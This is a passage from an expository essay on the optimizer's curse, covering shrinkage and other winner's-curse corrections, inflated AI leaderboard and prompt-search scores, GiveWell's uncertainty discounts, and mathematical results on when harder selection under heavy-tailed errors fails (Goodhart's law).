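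Someone who didn't know that could treat the nine uncertain boxes as one population. Their labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5. The reliability is about 0.07, so the box labelled 60 should contain about 49.4 coins, and the box with exactly 50 is the better choice by only about 0.6 coins. The forecast for the box labelled 60 is still more than four coins too high, because nine noisy labels give little information about the population they came from.

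When the list is short, the estimate of τ² is noisy, which Berman and colleagues name as the main weakness of empirical Bayes. The estimate can even come out negative, in which case they set it to zero. Every act then gets the same forecast, so the acts can't be ranked. A fully hierarchical model gives m and τ prior distributions and averages over the values that are plausible given the data, rather than relying on a single estimate. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman notes that both Smith and Winkler's paper and his own used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

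### Correcting the winner without a prior

"Inference on Winners" (2024), by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, presents a way to correct the winning estimate without a prior, which Berman and colleagues summarize and test. An act can win only if its estimate exceeds the runner-up's, so the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. The corrected figure is the true value that would make the observed estimate the median of this truncated distribution. Whichever act wins, the corrected figure is equally likely to be too high or too low.

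Suppose the top estimate is 131 and the errors have a standard deviation of 10. If the runner-up is at 118, the corrected figure is about 129. If the runner-up is at 130, the corrected figure drops to about 63, far below anything the agent observed. When an act with a much lower true value comes out on top, it usually beats the runner-up only narrowly, and the method has no prior to rule such a value out. Confidence intervals have the same problem and can become infinitely long when two acts have close estimates. Andrews and his colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, which restricts the answer to a band around the original estimate. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid's intervals wider than necessary in their simulations.

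If the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as the possible weightings of a portfolio, there is no runner-up. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives a formula for such cases that estimates the bias without solving the optimization problem again.

### The best correction depends on the aim

The simulations by Berman and colleagues cover several things a decision-maker might want from a correction. One set imitates Optimizely, a platform on which companies test versions of a web page. Each simulated test divided 5,700 visitors equally among two to ten versions, and 82% of the versions had no effect. No method was best for every aim:

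| Aim | Method that did best |
|---|---|
| A forecast that is right on average | Cross-fitting |
| A forecast with the smallest average squared error | Empirical Bayes for few versions, bootstrap for more |
| An interval that contains the true value 95% of the time | Empirical likelihood |
| The least regret | No correction |

The bootstrap repeats the selection on random resamples of the data to estimate how much selection inflates the winner's estimate. Empirical likelihood builds an interval from the data without assuming a particular distribution. Shrinkage isn't the best method in the first row because the proof that it removes the average disappointment assumes the right prior. Here the method had to estimate the prior from at most ten versions, and most true effects were exactly zero, which a normal prior doesn't allow for.

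Every version had the same number of visitors, so the estimates were almost equally reliable and shrinkage could hardly have changed the ranking. The last row is therefore only weak evidence against shrinkage, because the simulations don't test the case where it should improve choices, which is when estimates differ more in reliability.

A correction also has a drawback for a company that is deciding whether to replace its current design. Removing the bias usually makes the forecast more variable, so Berman and colleagues warn that the company may be unable to tell whether the new design is an improvement, and may reject one that is. When two treatments differ by at least 0.8 standard deviations of the outcome, they recommend no correction for any of these aims.

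### Shrinkage at Meta

Mudd and colleagues at Meta checked a correction against repeated experiments, which is a better test than simulation. They collected 167 of the company's online experiments, each with about 940 experimental units, that Meta had later repeated with the same treatment on new units. They adjusted each first result and measured how far it was from the second.

They tried two kinds of shrinkage. Global shrinkage uses the formula above with one τ for all experiments. Hybrid shrinkage, as they call it, gives each experiment its own prior variance, which grows with the size of the estimate. With a prior mean of zero, it replaces τ² in the formula with (Y² + τ²)/4. If τ and σ are both 1, global shrinkage halves every estimate, so 1 becomes 0.5 and 10 becomes 5. Hybrid shrinkage cuts 1 to 0.33 but leaves 10 at about 9.6. It treats a modest estimate as mostly noise and a very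 large one as almost entirely real, which makes sense if a few changes have large effects and errors are never that large.

| Method | Average distance from the repeat (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1.280 |
| Global shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

Global shrinkage reduced the average distance by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. Accuracy probably improved by more than that, because the repeats contain errors of their own, which no adjustment of the first result can remove. These figures are averages over all 167 experiments, so they don't show how much disappointment remained among the winners alone. In the team's simulations, no method beat global shrinkage when its prior was correct. Hybrid shrinkage did better when some true effects were much larger than a normal prior would allow.

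### Inflated winners in AI leaderboards

Leaderboards for AI models rank many systems by their scores on a limited set of tasks, so the top score should be too high for the same reason as the top health programme's estimated value. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this error in *SOTA or Luck?*. As of February 2026, 173 systems had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, and two were tied for the lead at 79.2%.

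Their correction is a form of bootstrap. They draw about 270 tasks at random from the 500, with replacement, and rank the systems again. They record how much higher the new winner scores on the sample than on the full set. After 5,000 such draws, they average the excess and scale it down to allow for the smaller samples. Sampling whole tasks preserves the errors that systems share when a task happens to be hard for all of them.

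The leaders' score fell by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. That correction is small, but it is larger than 7 of the 13 rises in the leaderboard's top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a test with 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. The correction doesn't adjust for other causes of inflated scores, such as test questions leaking into a model's training data.

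Developers also try many prompts on a single model and report the best score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such searches for 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They report that the best prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, depending on the subject and search method, while the estimate from their own method, SIREN, was within 0.2 points.

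Most of that gap probably comes from the choice of baseline, not the optimizer's curse. The researchers measured both figures against the expected score of SIREN's own selection rule, which picks a prompt at random and gives one that scores five points higher only about 5% more weight. That expected score is therefore close to the average of all the shortlisted prompts, and a really good prompt would beat it without any luck. In a fairer comparison from the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. The best prompt's score on the full set was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this held-out score.

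## When the prior is wrong or unknown

Shrinkage removes the average disappointment only if the agent's prior and error model are right. A posterior mean is an average over the agent's own beliefs, so even an agent with an absurd prior expects its forecasts to be right on average. Whether they are depends on how much the acts actually differ in value and how large the errors are.

### What a mistaken prior leaves uncorrected

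Suppose the agent believes that its estimates have reliability r′ when the true figure is r. Measuring everything from the average act, it forecasts r′ times the top estimate, but the chosen act is worth only r times the top estimate on average. Since the highest of n estimates averages √(τ² + σ²)·κ(n):

remaining disappointment = (r′ − r) · √(τ² + σ²) · κ(n)

If τ and σ are both 1, the true reliability is 0.5. An agent that believes τ is 2 calculates a reliability of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and shrinks its estimates too little:

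| Number of acts | Disappointment with no correction | Disappointment with the mistaken prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 |

The mistaken correction removes 40% of the disappointment regardless of the number of acts, so the remaining 60% grows as the agent compares more acts. An agent that believes τ is 0.5 shrinks its estimates too much, and its chosen acts turn out better than forecast by the same amounts.

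A mistake about the prior mean, by contrast, shifts every forecast by the same amount, however many acts the agent compares. If the agent believes the mean is m′ instead of m, that amount is (1 − r)(m′ − m). For example, if a foundation thinks the average programme saves 110 lives when it really saves 100, and the reliability is 0.5, it will forecast 5 lives too many for each programme.

When all the estimates are equally reliable, these mistakes affect only the forecast. When they aren't, either mistake can change the choice, as in the earlier comparison between an established programme and a speculative one:

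| Prior | Forecast for the established programme (estimate 110) | Forecast for the speculative programme (estimate 130) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: mean 100, standard deviation 10 | 108 | 106 |
| Standard deviation too large: 20 | 109 | 115 |
| Mean too high: 110 | 110 | 114 |

A long list of estimates can expose some mistaken priors. The agent that wrongly believes τ is 2 expects its estimates to have a variance of 5, and after 1,000 acts it will see a variance close to 2. But suppose it believes that the true values have a variance of 1.6 and the errors a variance of 0.4. It then expects the correct total of 2, calculates the same mistaken reliability of 0.8, and is just as disappointed. If everything is normally distributed, a list with one estimate per act can't reveal this mistake, however long it is. The agent would have to evaluate the same acts again or find out how they turned out.

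A reader commenting on the charity-research essay *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) showed that a mistaken prior can make a Bayesian do worse than picking at random. Suppose an agent wants the coin most likely to land heads. It knows that one coin lands heads 70% of the time. Twenty other coins are fair, but the agent doesn't know that and considers every possible bias equally likely. It flips each of the twenty twice. Bayes' rule then gives any coin that landed heads both times a 75% chance of heads, which beats the known coin. At least one of the twenty will land heads twice in 99.7% of trials, so the agent picks the best coin in about 0.3% of trials, compared with about 5% for a random pick.

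Another reader replied that the example only shows that the agent should have had a better prior, since most coins are close to fair. That is true, and a better prior is easy to identify for coins, but the people who rank charities disagree about whether anyone can identify one for charities.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, an American organization that researches charities and directs donations to them, set out its position in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticized donors who multiply several rough guesses together and give to whichever charity scores highest. One of his examples came from Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate to effective charities. Crouch had defended a charity that treats children for intestinal worms by calculating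 that, even if everything it spent outside its treatment programmes was wasted, a healthy year of life would cost only $4.60 instead of $3.40. Karnofsky objected that Crouch had allowed for waste but taken the $3.40 estimate literally.

His premises are that the errors in such estimates are often as large as the real differences between charities, and that people already know something about how much good an action typically does. The shrinkage formula then implies that a rough estimate should barely change a donor's expectations. Suppose the value of a person's actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The reliability is 1/(X² + 1), so the expected value is X/(X² + 1). This peaks at 0.5 when X is 1, then falls to about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000, so above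 1 a larger claim makes the action less attractive.

Karnofsky applied this to "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. A cautious donor might assume a 99.99% chance that the threat is empty. If the threatened harm is X, the expected harm is still 0.0001X, which the stranger can make as large as they like by naming a larger X. When X is a million, the donor's estimate is 100, while Karnofsky's formula gives one millionth.

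He nevertheless thought that donors could seldom make the adjustment by explicit calculation. His example was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, which added ten imaginary average reviews to each beer's real ones. The average score was 3.66, so a beer with three five-star reviews scored only 3.97. This is shrinkage with a reliability of v/(v + 10), where v is the number of real reviews. BeerAdvocate had the average score of all its beers, though it gave no reason for adding ten imaginary reviews rather than one or a hundred. Donors don't have even an average to start from, because it isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and nobody has the figures for any of these groups. Karnofsky preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it, although he admitted that people can use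 intuition as an excuse to believe what they want.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, answered that his group already adjusted its estimates informally. He accepted the principle but rejected the normal prior for Pascal's Mugging. The result that larger claims deserve less weight depends on that prior and on the assumption that the error grows in proportion to the claim. Ord also pointed out that Karnofsky had given a reason to calculate expected value properly, not to stop maximizing it. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post, replied that the practical difficulty was the point. Even if maximizing expected value is the right goal, he argued, writing down probabilities and payoffs may be a bad way to pursue it, just as simulating particles would be a bad way to explain the Second World War.

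Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the assumed spread of the prior matters. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that this was at the edge of the top 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, which he took to be GiveWell's view, a typical charity spends about $4,500 per life saved. If they differ by a factor of 10, which he attributed to Giving What We Can, it spends about $260. Each group would shrink its estimates towards its own figure for a typical charity, but neither had measured the spread.

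Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tried to avoid part of this problem. If an estimate is uncertain enough, shrinkage moves it almost all the way to the average for other donations, so a donor who doesn't know that average can still conclude that the opportunity is unlikely to be extraordinary. But the estimate is uncertain enough only if its error is much larger than the real differences between donations. The donor therefore still needs some idea of the spread, which is the part of the prior that matters more as the search grows.

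### Is the Bayesian solution straightforward?

In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser called the solution "rather straightforward". The mathematics is straightforward, but one commenter objected that it wasn't obvious which prior to use. The commenter suggested that a simple rule, to trust an estimate less when it depends on a longer chain of reasoning, might have a similar but weaker effect.

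The 2019 essay *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* develops this objection. Its author had worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly as the person responsible for its main cost-effectiveness models. "Wrong-way reduction" is the writer David Chapman's term for a simple solution to a hard problem, where the solution requires something people don't have. The author accepts that Smith and Winkler's method may be excellent for an organization with a long record of estimates and precisely measured results. But few charitable programmes have been rigorously evaluated, and for novel causes nobody has had the chance to collect the data.

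A common substitute for data is to treat every possibility as equally likely, but the resulting prior depends on how the possibilities are described. In the essay's words, "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Suppose a donor knows only that a charity spends between $1,000 and $100,000 per life saved. If every cost in that range is equally likely, there is a 9% chance that the charity spends less than $10,000 per life. The donor could equally well describe the charity as saving between 10 and 1,000 lives per million dollars. If every number in that range is equally likely, the chance that it spends less than $10,000 per life is 91%, even though the donor knows the same thing in both cases.

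Intuition is the other substitute. The essay's author first guessed that scientists have a 1 in 10,000 chance of emulating a human brain on a computer within the author's lifetime, then thought it might be 1 in 100, and settled on 1 in 1,000. The author also doubts that Karnofsky was using a prior. Anyone who can draw a prior can do the calculation, even if the prior is poorly justified, so someone who says the calculation is usually impossible is probably just thinking critically.

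The best reply, from a commenter, was that a Bayesian always has a prior. Ranking acts by their raw estimates, without stating a prior, amounts to setting the reliability to 1. In the shrinkage formula, that requires the true values to have infinite spread, which nobody believes. A 2015 post on Gelman's blog, *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities is that they tend to be too strong*, has an example of the damage this can do, using data on whether attractive parents have a different ratio of daughters to sons than other parents. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about a fifth of the time. A uniform prior, which treats all differences as equally likely, turns this weak evidence into a 90% probability that the difference goes in the observed direction. If real differences are typically a third as large as the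 standard error, the probability is only 66%.

This reply succeeds against anyone who takes estimates at face value and calls that neutral. It is less effective against the essay, which proposes using several different models, asking experts, and funding programmes whose results will become visible. The essay's example is GiveWell's support for deworming in places where most infections are light. GiveWell extrapolated from a study in an area with much heavier infections. A more sceptical donor might have asked specialists whether treating light infections was worth the money.

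These methods are also subject to the curse, because a donor who funds whatever looks good under the most models, or whatever feels most promising, is still choosing by an uncertain score. The author agreed with this in the discussion. The two sides still disagree about whether an explicit prior leads to better choices than informed judgement, and neither had data on the question. The author observed that successful venture capitalists rarely do Bayesian calculations. A commenter who had interned at a small venture capital firm replied that the firm's estimates were cruder than those of charity researchers.

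### How much the assumed distributions matter

Even two people who agree about the average and the spread may disagree about the correction. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) imagines a government that tests 2,000 health interventions whose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the trials have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 3. If officials know which trials are which, they should expect an intervention's true quality to be half the measured result in a precise trial and a tenth of it in a noisy one.

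Suppose instead that the officials can't tell how noisy each trial was. A very high result is then evidence that the trial was a noisy one:

| Trial result | Chance that the trial was precise | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 65% | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 39% | 0.64 |
| 4.5 | 4% | 0.52 |
| 10.0 | almost 0% | 1.00 |

An intervention with a result of 4.5 is, on average, worse than one with a result of 2.5. So the higher estimate isn't always the better choice, even when the officials have the same prior for every intervention and the same information about every trial. Neyman then makes the size of the error vary continuously, following a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal). Expected quality now peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and falls for higher results. However high the result, the officials could not conclude that an intervention is probably in the top quarter.

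The size of the correction also depends on the scale of measurement. A technical note published by GiveWell applies shrinkage to logarithms, which suits cost-effectiveness estimates because analysts get them by multiplying uncertain figures. Suppose a charity is estimated to be 100 times as cost-effective as a typical one, and the estimate's reliability is 0.5. Shrinking the estimate itself reduces this to about 50 times, while shrinking its logarithm gives a median of 10 times.

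In a later review of his post, Neyman argued that the discount for speculative causes may be smaller than his model implies. The model treats a rough estimate as a noisy measurement of everything that matters, but an analyst may measure some effects accurately and leave out others. If the omitted effects are as likely to be good as bad, whatever the measured ones are, the estimate is the best guess and needs no shrinkage. Choosing the highest such estimate causes no disappointment on average. Neyman thought that speculative causes were mostly of this kind, and that the best-looking ones were therefore still better than well-tested ones, though he expected good counterarguments. One is that analysts are often guessing even at the effects they include in their estimates for speculative causes.

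### What GiveWell does

GiveWell's current approach dates from a contest it held for criticism of its work. One of the winners, Noah Haber, argued that programmes pass GiveWell's cost-effectiveness threshold partly because their estimates happen to be too high. He proposed that GiveWell calculate a range for each programme's cost-effectiveness and base its decisions on a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell expected his entry to change how it accounts for uncertainty.

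GiveWell rejected that rule in December 2023, in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It argued that it already discounts doubtful evidence before entering it into its models, so Haber's rule would penalize the same uncertainty twice. If nobody has discounted the evidence first, the rule can also penalize uncertainty too little. The 20th percentiles around the raw estimates are about 106 lives for the established programme above and 113 for the speculative one, so the rule would still favour the speculative programme, even though it would save fewer lives in expectation under the correct prior.

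GiveWell's discounts vary greatly. One study found that deworming children raised their income as adults by 10%. Nobody has replicated the result, and GiveWell counts only 13% of it, an increase of 1.3%. It keeps 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements and nearly all of that of preventive malaria medicine, for which it considers the trials especially good. These percentages work like reliabilities with a prior mean of zero, except that staff set them by judgement. GiveWell decided against formal priors because they would take a lot of time and still be subjective, and because the statistical software they require would make its models less accessible. It discounts individual figures, not a programme's final score, because staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a final score is.

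Staff can judge each figure separately, because a correct posterior mean needs no further adjustment for selection. But they have to apply the discounts consistently, and GiveWell found places where its staff hadn't. To account for insecticide resistance, it had reduced the estimated benefit of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad and by 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It based these discounts on tests so noisy that the results in many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. GiveWell suspected that it might be sending too little money to Chad as a result. It acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether its discounts were the right size, because it doesn't observe the true effects.

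Since then GiveWell has begun to compare its forecasts with results. In July 2025 it published *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, which reviews grants two or three years after GiveWell made them. Twelve days later it corrected an error in the review of New Incentives, a programme that pays Nigerian families to vaccinate their children. GiveWell now estimates that New Incentives is about twice as cost-effective as first thought. But early data on a water treatment programme in Malawi and Uganda indicated that it was reaching fewer people than GiveWell had estimated.

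Such reviews remain uncommon. GiveWell approved 131 grants worth $418 million in its 2025 grantmaking year, but according to its *May 2026 Updates*, it evaluates only some completed grants. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a webinar about four of the reviews, a speaker said such systematic comparisons are extremely rare among funders. In *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), Giving What We Can credits GiveWell with progress since 2023 on forecast reviews and on handling uncertainty, but still wants it to justify its subjective inputs better.

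### Where a grounded prior would come from

A funder with enough of these comparisons could estimate reliability directly. If programmes with estimates 20 lives above average turn out to save 10 more lives than average, the reliability is about 0.5. When τ and σ are equal and the funder measures outcomes perfectly, the standard error of the estimated reliability is about 0.1 with 25 randomly chosen programmes and about 0.25 with four. With only four, the funder could hardly tell a good correction from a useless one.

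A funder can learn how its estimates relate to true effects from the programmes it funded, even if they all had high estimates, provided it chose them by their estimates alone. In Senn's drug simulations, the relation between measured and true effects was about the same among selected drugs as among random ones. The condition isn't met if the funder reviews only the programmes that are easiest to assess, or those it already suspects have gone wrong.

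Measuring the outcomes is harder. A lookback can count the children vaccinated, but the number of deaths prevented still comes from a model. If that model and the original forecast use the same wrong figure for the effect of a vaccine, the two estimates will agree and both will be wrong. This is systematic error, which doesn't average out when the same evaluation is repeated. GiveWell has also compared 198 of its forecasts of specific events with what happened. That shows whether its staff give sensible probabilities, but not whether a programme was as valuable as they thought.

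Meta could check its corrections because companies that run online experiments can quickly test the same change on new users and measure the same quantity again. But a funder that tries to prevent a rare disaster may never find out whether its grant made a difference, and a funder of basic research may have to wait decades. By then the programme, the people running it and the methods of estimation will probably all have changed.

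When an act has no precedent, the agent has to decide which familiar acts it resembles. Someone considering the first programme to release genetically modified mosquitoes could compare it with other malaria programmes, other new technologies or past attempts to alter an ecosystem. Each group has its own average and spread, and the agent can't tell from the records within a group which group is the right one.

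## How the distribution of errors decides whether harder selection helps

An unfamiliar kind of act may have unusually large errors in its estimated value. The normal model barely allows for this, because errors of more than a few standard deviations almost never occur in it. In this model, a longer list of acts therefore always raises the expected true value of the chosen act. Under other distributions, it may not. The result depends most on how common the largest errors are, because a search over many acts finds those errors.

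### Errors that never exceed a limit

Suppose no estimate is off by more than ε in either direction. Here ε stands for the largest possible error, not the error of one particular act. The chosen act c then falls short of the best act b by at most 2ε, however many acts the agent compares. The proof takes two lines:

μ_c ≥ Y_c − ε ≥ Y_b − ε

Y_b − ε ≥ (μ_b − ε) − ε = μ_b − 2ε

The first line holds because c's error is at most ε and c has the highest estimate. The second holds because b's error is at most ε. If a foundation's studies are never off by more than 10 lives, the programme it funds saves at most 20 fewer lives than the best one, however many programmes the foundation compares.

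The full loss of 2ε can occur. If the best programme saves 120 lives and its study is 10 too low, while another saves 100 and its study is 10 too high, both estimates are 110, and the foundation could fund the worse programme and save 20 fewer lives. The bound is useful only when the best and worst programmes differ by more than 20 lives, because otherwise even funding the worst one would satisfy it.

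Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, prove the same bound and warn that its assumption is strong, because the limit has to hold for every act the agent could choose. An error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger among the acts that optimization reaches. If 1% of estimates are wildly wrong, a check of 100 random estimates would find none of them 37% of the time, but a search over 1,000 acts would include about ten.

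### Light-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, but they quickly become rarer as they get larger. If the standard deviation is 1, about 14% of the errors above 1 are also above 2, but only 0.9% of the errors above 4 are also above 5. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with errors like these, the average true value of the acts with estimates above a threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. They assume that the errors are independent of the true values, that the true values have no upper limit, and that the share of errors above x that are also above x + 1 falls to zero as x grows.

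For any value k, an act worth less than k needs an error above t − k to reach a threshold t, while an act worth more than k + 1 needs an error of at most t − k − 1. As t rises, the larger error becomes so much rarer than the smaller one that nearly all the acts above the threshold are worth at least k. This is true however large k is.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study best-of-n, in which an AI system generates n answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. If true values have an upper limit and the errors are normal and independent, the expected true value of the chosen answer never falls as n grows, and it approaches that limit. With such errors, each extra unit of estimated value raises the expected true value by the posterior variance divided by the error variance σ². This ratio equals the reliability r in the normal model. For other distributions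 of true values it can shrink towards zero, but it is never negative.

Exponential errors are the borderline case. The share of errors above x that are also above x + 1 is the same for every x, so beyond some point a higher estimate gives no further evidence of a higher true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive this result for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their formula implies that selection can raise the average true value from 0.50 to at most 0.58 if the errors average 1, and to at most 0.90 if they average 0.1.

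### Heavy-tailed errors

With heavy-tailed errors, extreme selection can be no better than a random choice. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa proved this in 2023, in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. As the agent raises its threshold, the average true value of the acts above it falls back to the average of all acts. In the version that Kwa and colleagues published a year later, the theorem has three assumptions:

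1. The errors are independent of the true values, and the true values have a finite average.
2. The errors are subexponential, which means that when two errors add up to a very large total, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
3. Very high true values are much rarer than equally large errors. The ratio of their probabilities has to shrink faster than 1/tᵖ for some p above 1, where t is the size.

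Normal true values with power-law errors (errors whose chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x) meet all three.

An act can have a very high estimate because its true value is very high, because its error is very large, or because both are fairly large. The third assumption makes the first case rare, and subexponential errors make the combination rare. Almost all acts with extreme estimates are therefore acts of ordinary value with very large errors.

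Among these ordinary acts, a higher true value hardly raises the chance of reaching a high threshold. Suppose the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³. To reach an estimate of 100, an act worth 2 needs an error above 98 and an act worth 0 needs an error above 100, so the better act is only 6% more likely to reach it. If errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the act worth 2 would be about 80 million times as likely to reach even a threshold of 10. Raising the threshold therefore removes low-value acts when errors are normal, but mostly removes acts with smaller errors when errors are heavy-tailed.

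Choosing the act with the highest estimate is never worse on average than choosing at random, as long as the errors are independent of the true values, because a better act is then at least as likely as a worse one to have the highest estimate.

### An example with rare blunders

Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution and 99% of estimates are exactly right. The other 1% contain a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, which adds an amount drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 100. The agent takes the act with the highest estimate:

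| Number of acts | Chance of at least one blunder | Average top estimate | True value of the chosen act | True value of the best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 22% | 25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 39% | 46 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 81 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 288 | 0.01 | 3.2 |

If the list contains no blunders, the agent takes the best act. If it contains any, an act with a blunder almost always has the highest estimate, and its true value averages about zero because blunders affect good and bad acts alike. The agent does best with about 25 acts. With 1,000, even though 99% of its estimates are perfect, it does about as well as it would by choosing at random.

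The blunders make the average estimate 1 too high. Subtracting 1 from every estimate would make them all unbiased without changing any choice.

This pattern can't be inferred from the standard deviation of the errors, which is about 14. Normal errors with the same standard deviation would give the agent an average true value of 0.11 with 10 acts and 0.23 with 1,000. So the blunders are much less harmful than normal errors on a short list and more harmful on a long one. An exponential distribution isn't heavy-tailed enough for Thomas and Kwa's theorem to apply, so the true value settles at 0.01 instead of zero. The difference hardly matters, because the blunders are so much larger than the true values.

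An agent that knew how common and how large the blunders were could avoid nearly all the loss. Fewer than one act in three million is really worth 5 or more, so the agent would treat an estimate of 5 as almost certainly a blunder. If it ranked the acts by posterior mean, it would prefer those with estimates of about 3.4, and with 1,000 acts to choose from, its choice would be worth about 3.0 on average. But it would have to learn about the blunders from experience, and a record of 100 past estimates would contain only about one blunder.

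Smaller errors can produce the same pattern. Kwa and colleagues simulated lists of up to 65,536 acts in which the errors had half the standard deviation of the true values. They tried six combinations with errors from either a log-normal distribution or a Student's t distribution, which looks like a normal distribution but has power-law tails. In five of them, the true value of the chosen act rose as the list grew, then began to fall at roughly 100 or 1,000 acts.

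### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the same model to make Goodhart's law precise. The goal is the true value, and the measure is the goal plus an independent error. They ask whether the measure still correlates with the goal among the acts that score highest on the measure. Optimizing the measure further is useless if that correlation is about zero, which is the weak form of the law, and harmful if it is negative, which is the strong form.

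With normal errors, the correlation falls towards zero so slowly that it probably won't cause trouble in practice. When the goal is bounded, exponential errors lead to the weak form and power-law errors to the strong form. The strong form arises because large power-law errors tend to exceed any threshold by an amount proportional to the threshold. An act with a low true value needs a larger error to enter the top group, so it usually enters by a wider margin. The worse acts in the group therefore tend to have the higher scores.

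El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule for how hard it is safe to select. If the correlation between measure and goal across all acts is ρ, selecting a share of the acts smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is just under half of the acts for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These thresholds depend on an independent power-law error and a bounded goal, and even then they are too strict. The rule is an approximation for very small errors and leaves out constant factors. We can calculate the averages directly for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.9, and errors whose chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power of 2.5:

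| Acts selected | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.74 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 |

Harder selection does backfire, but only beyond about the top 10%. Even the top 1% is slightly better than the top half.

If the goal also has a power-law tail, the problem starts only with much harder selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the rule would advise against selecting fewer than one act in 256, the strong form appears only at about one act in four million. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation within the top group approaches 1, and harder selection keeps working. This might be true of charities if the best are far better than typical ones, but the errors in estimates of their value could be just as extreme.

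### When the error depends on the act

Independence is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. A plan that departs further from precedent can do more good or more harm, and is also harder to evaluate. Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors probably aren't independent of true values. They think this explains why optimizing a score eventually lowered true quality in other researchers' experiments, even though the scores that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed.

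Dependence does little damage in the simplest case. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the goal and the error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among acts that score above a high threshold m, the goal averages about:

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If the goal varies more than the error, a + c is positive and the average keeps rising with m. They call this the benign form, because the goal still increases without limit even as the correlation within the top group fades to zero. If the error varies more than the goal, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the average is −0.25m, so acts with higher scores are worse on average.

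Harder selection can also fail with normal errors if the worst acts have the largest errors, as in Yudkowsky's example of the acts worth −$20. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that when errors are normal and their size depends on the true value, the true value of the chosen act approaches that of the acts with the largest errors as n grows.

In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, the true value of the selected act eventually fell in four of the six cases where worse acts had larger errors. In one of those four, the estimates still ranked the better of two acts higher about 83% of the time.

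A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that selection can fail even if the agent estimates the best acts without error. True values are standard normal. Estimates of acts worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the agent estimates every other act exactly. All the estimates are unbiased, and about 16% of acts are worth more than 1. But an estimate above 5 almost always belongs to an act in the middle group, because an error of two or three standard deviations is far more common than a true value of 5. Acts with estimates above 5 are worth only 0.36 on average.

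As the threshold rises, the true value of the selected acts approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the acts at the top of the middle group need the smallest errors to pass. Their point still holds, since harder selection would raise the true value without limit if every act had errors with a standard deviation of 2. Estimating only the best acts more accurately caps it at 1.

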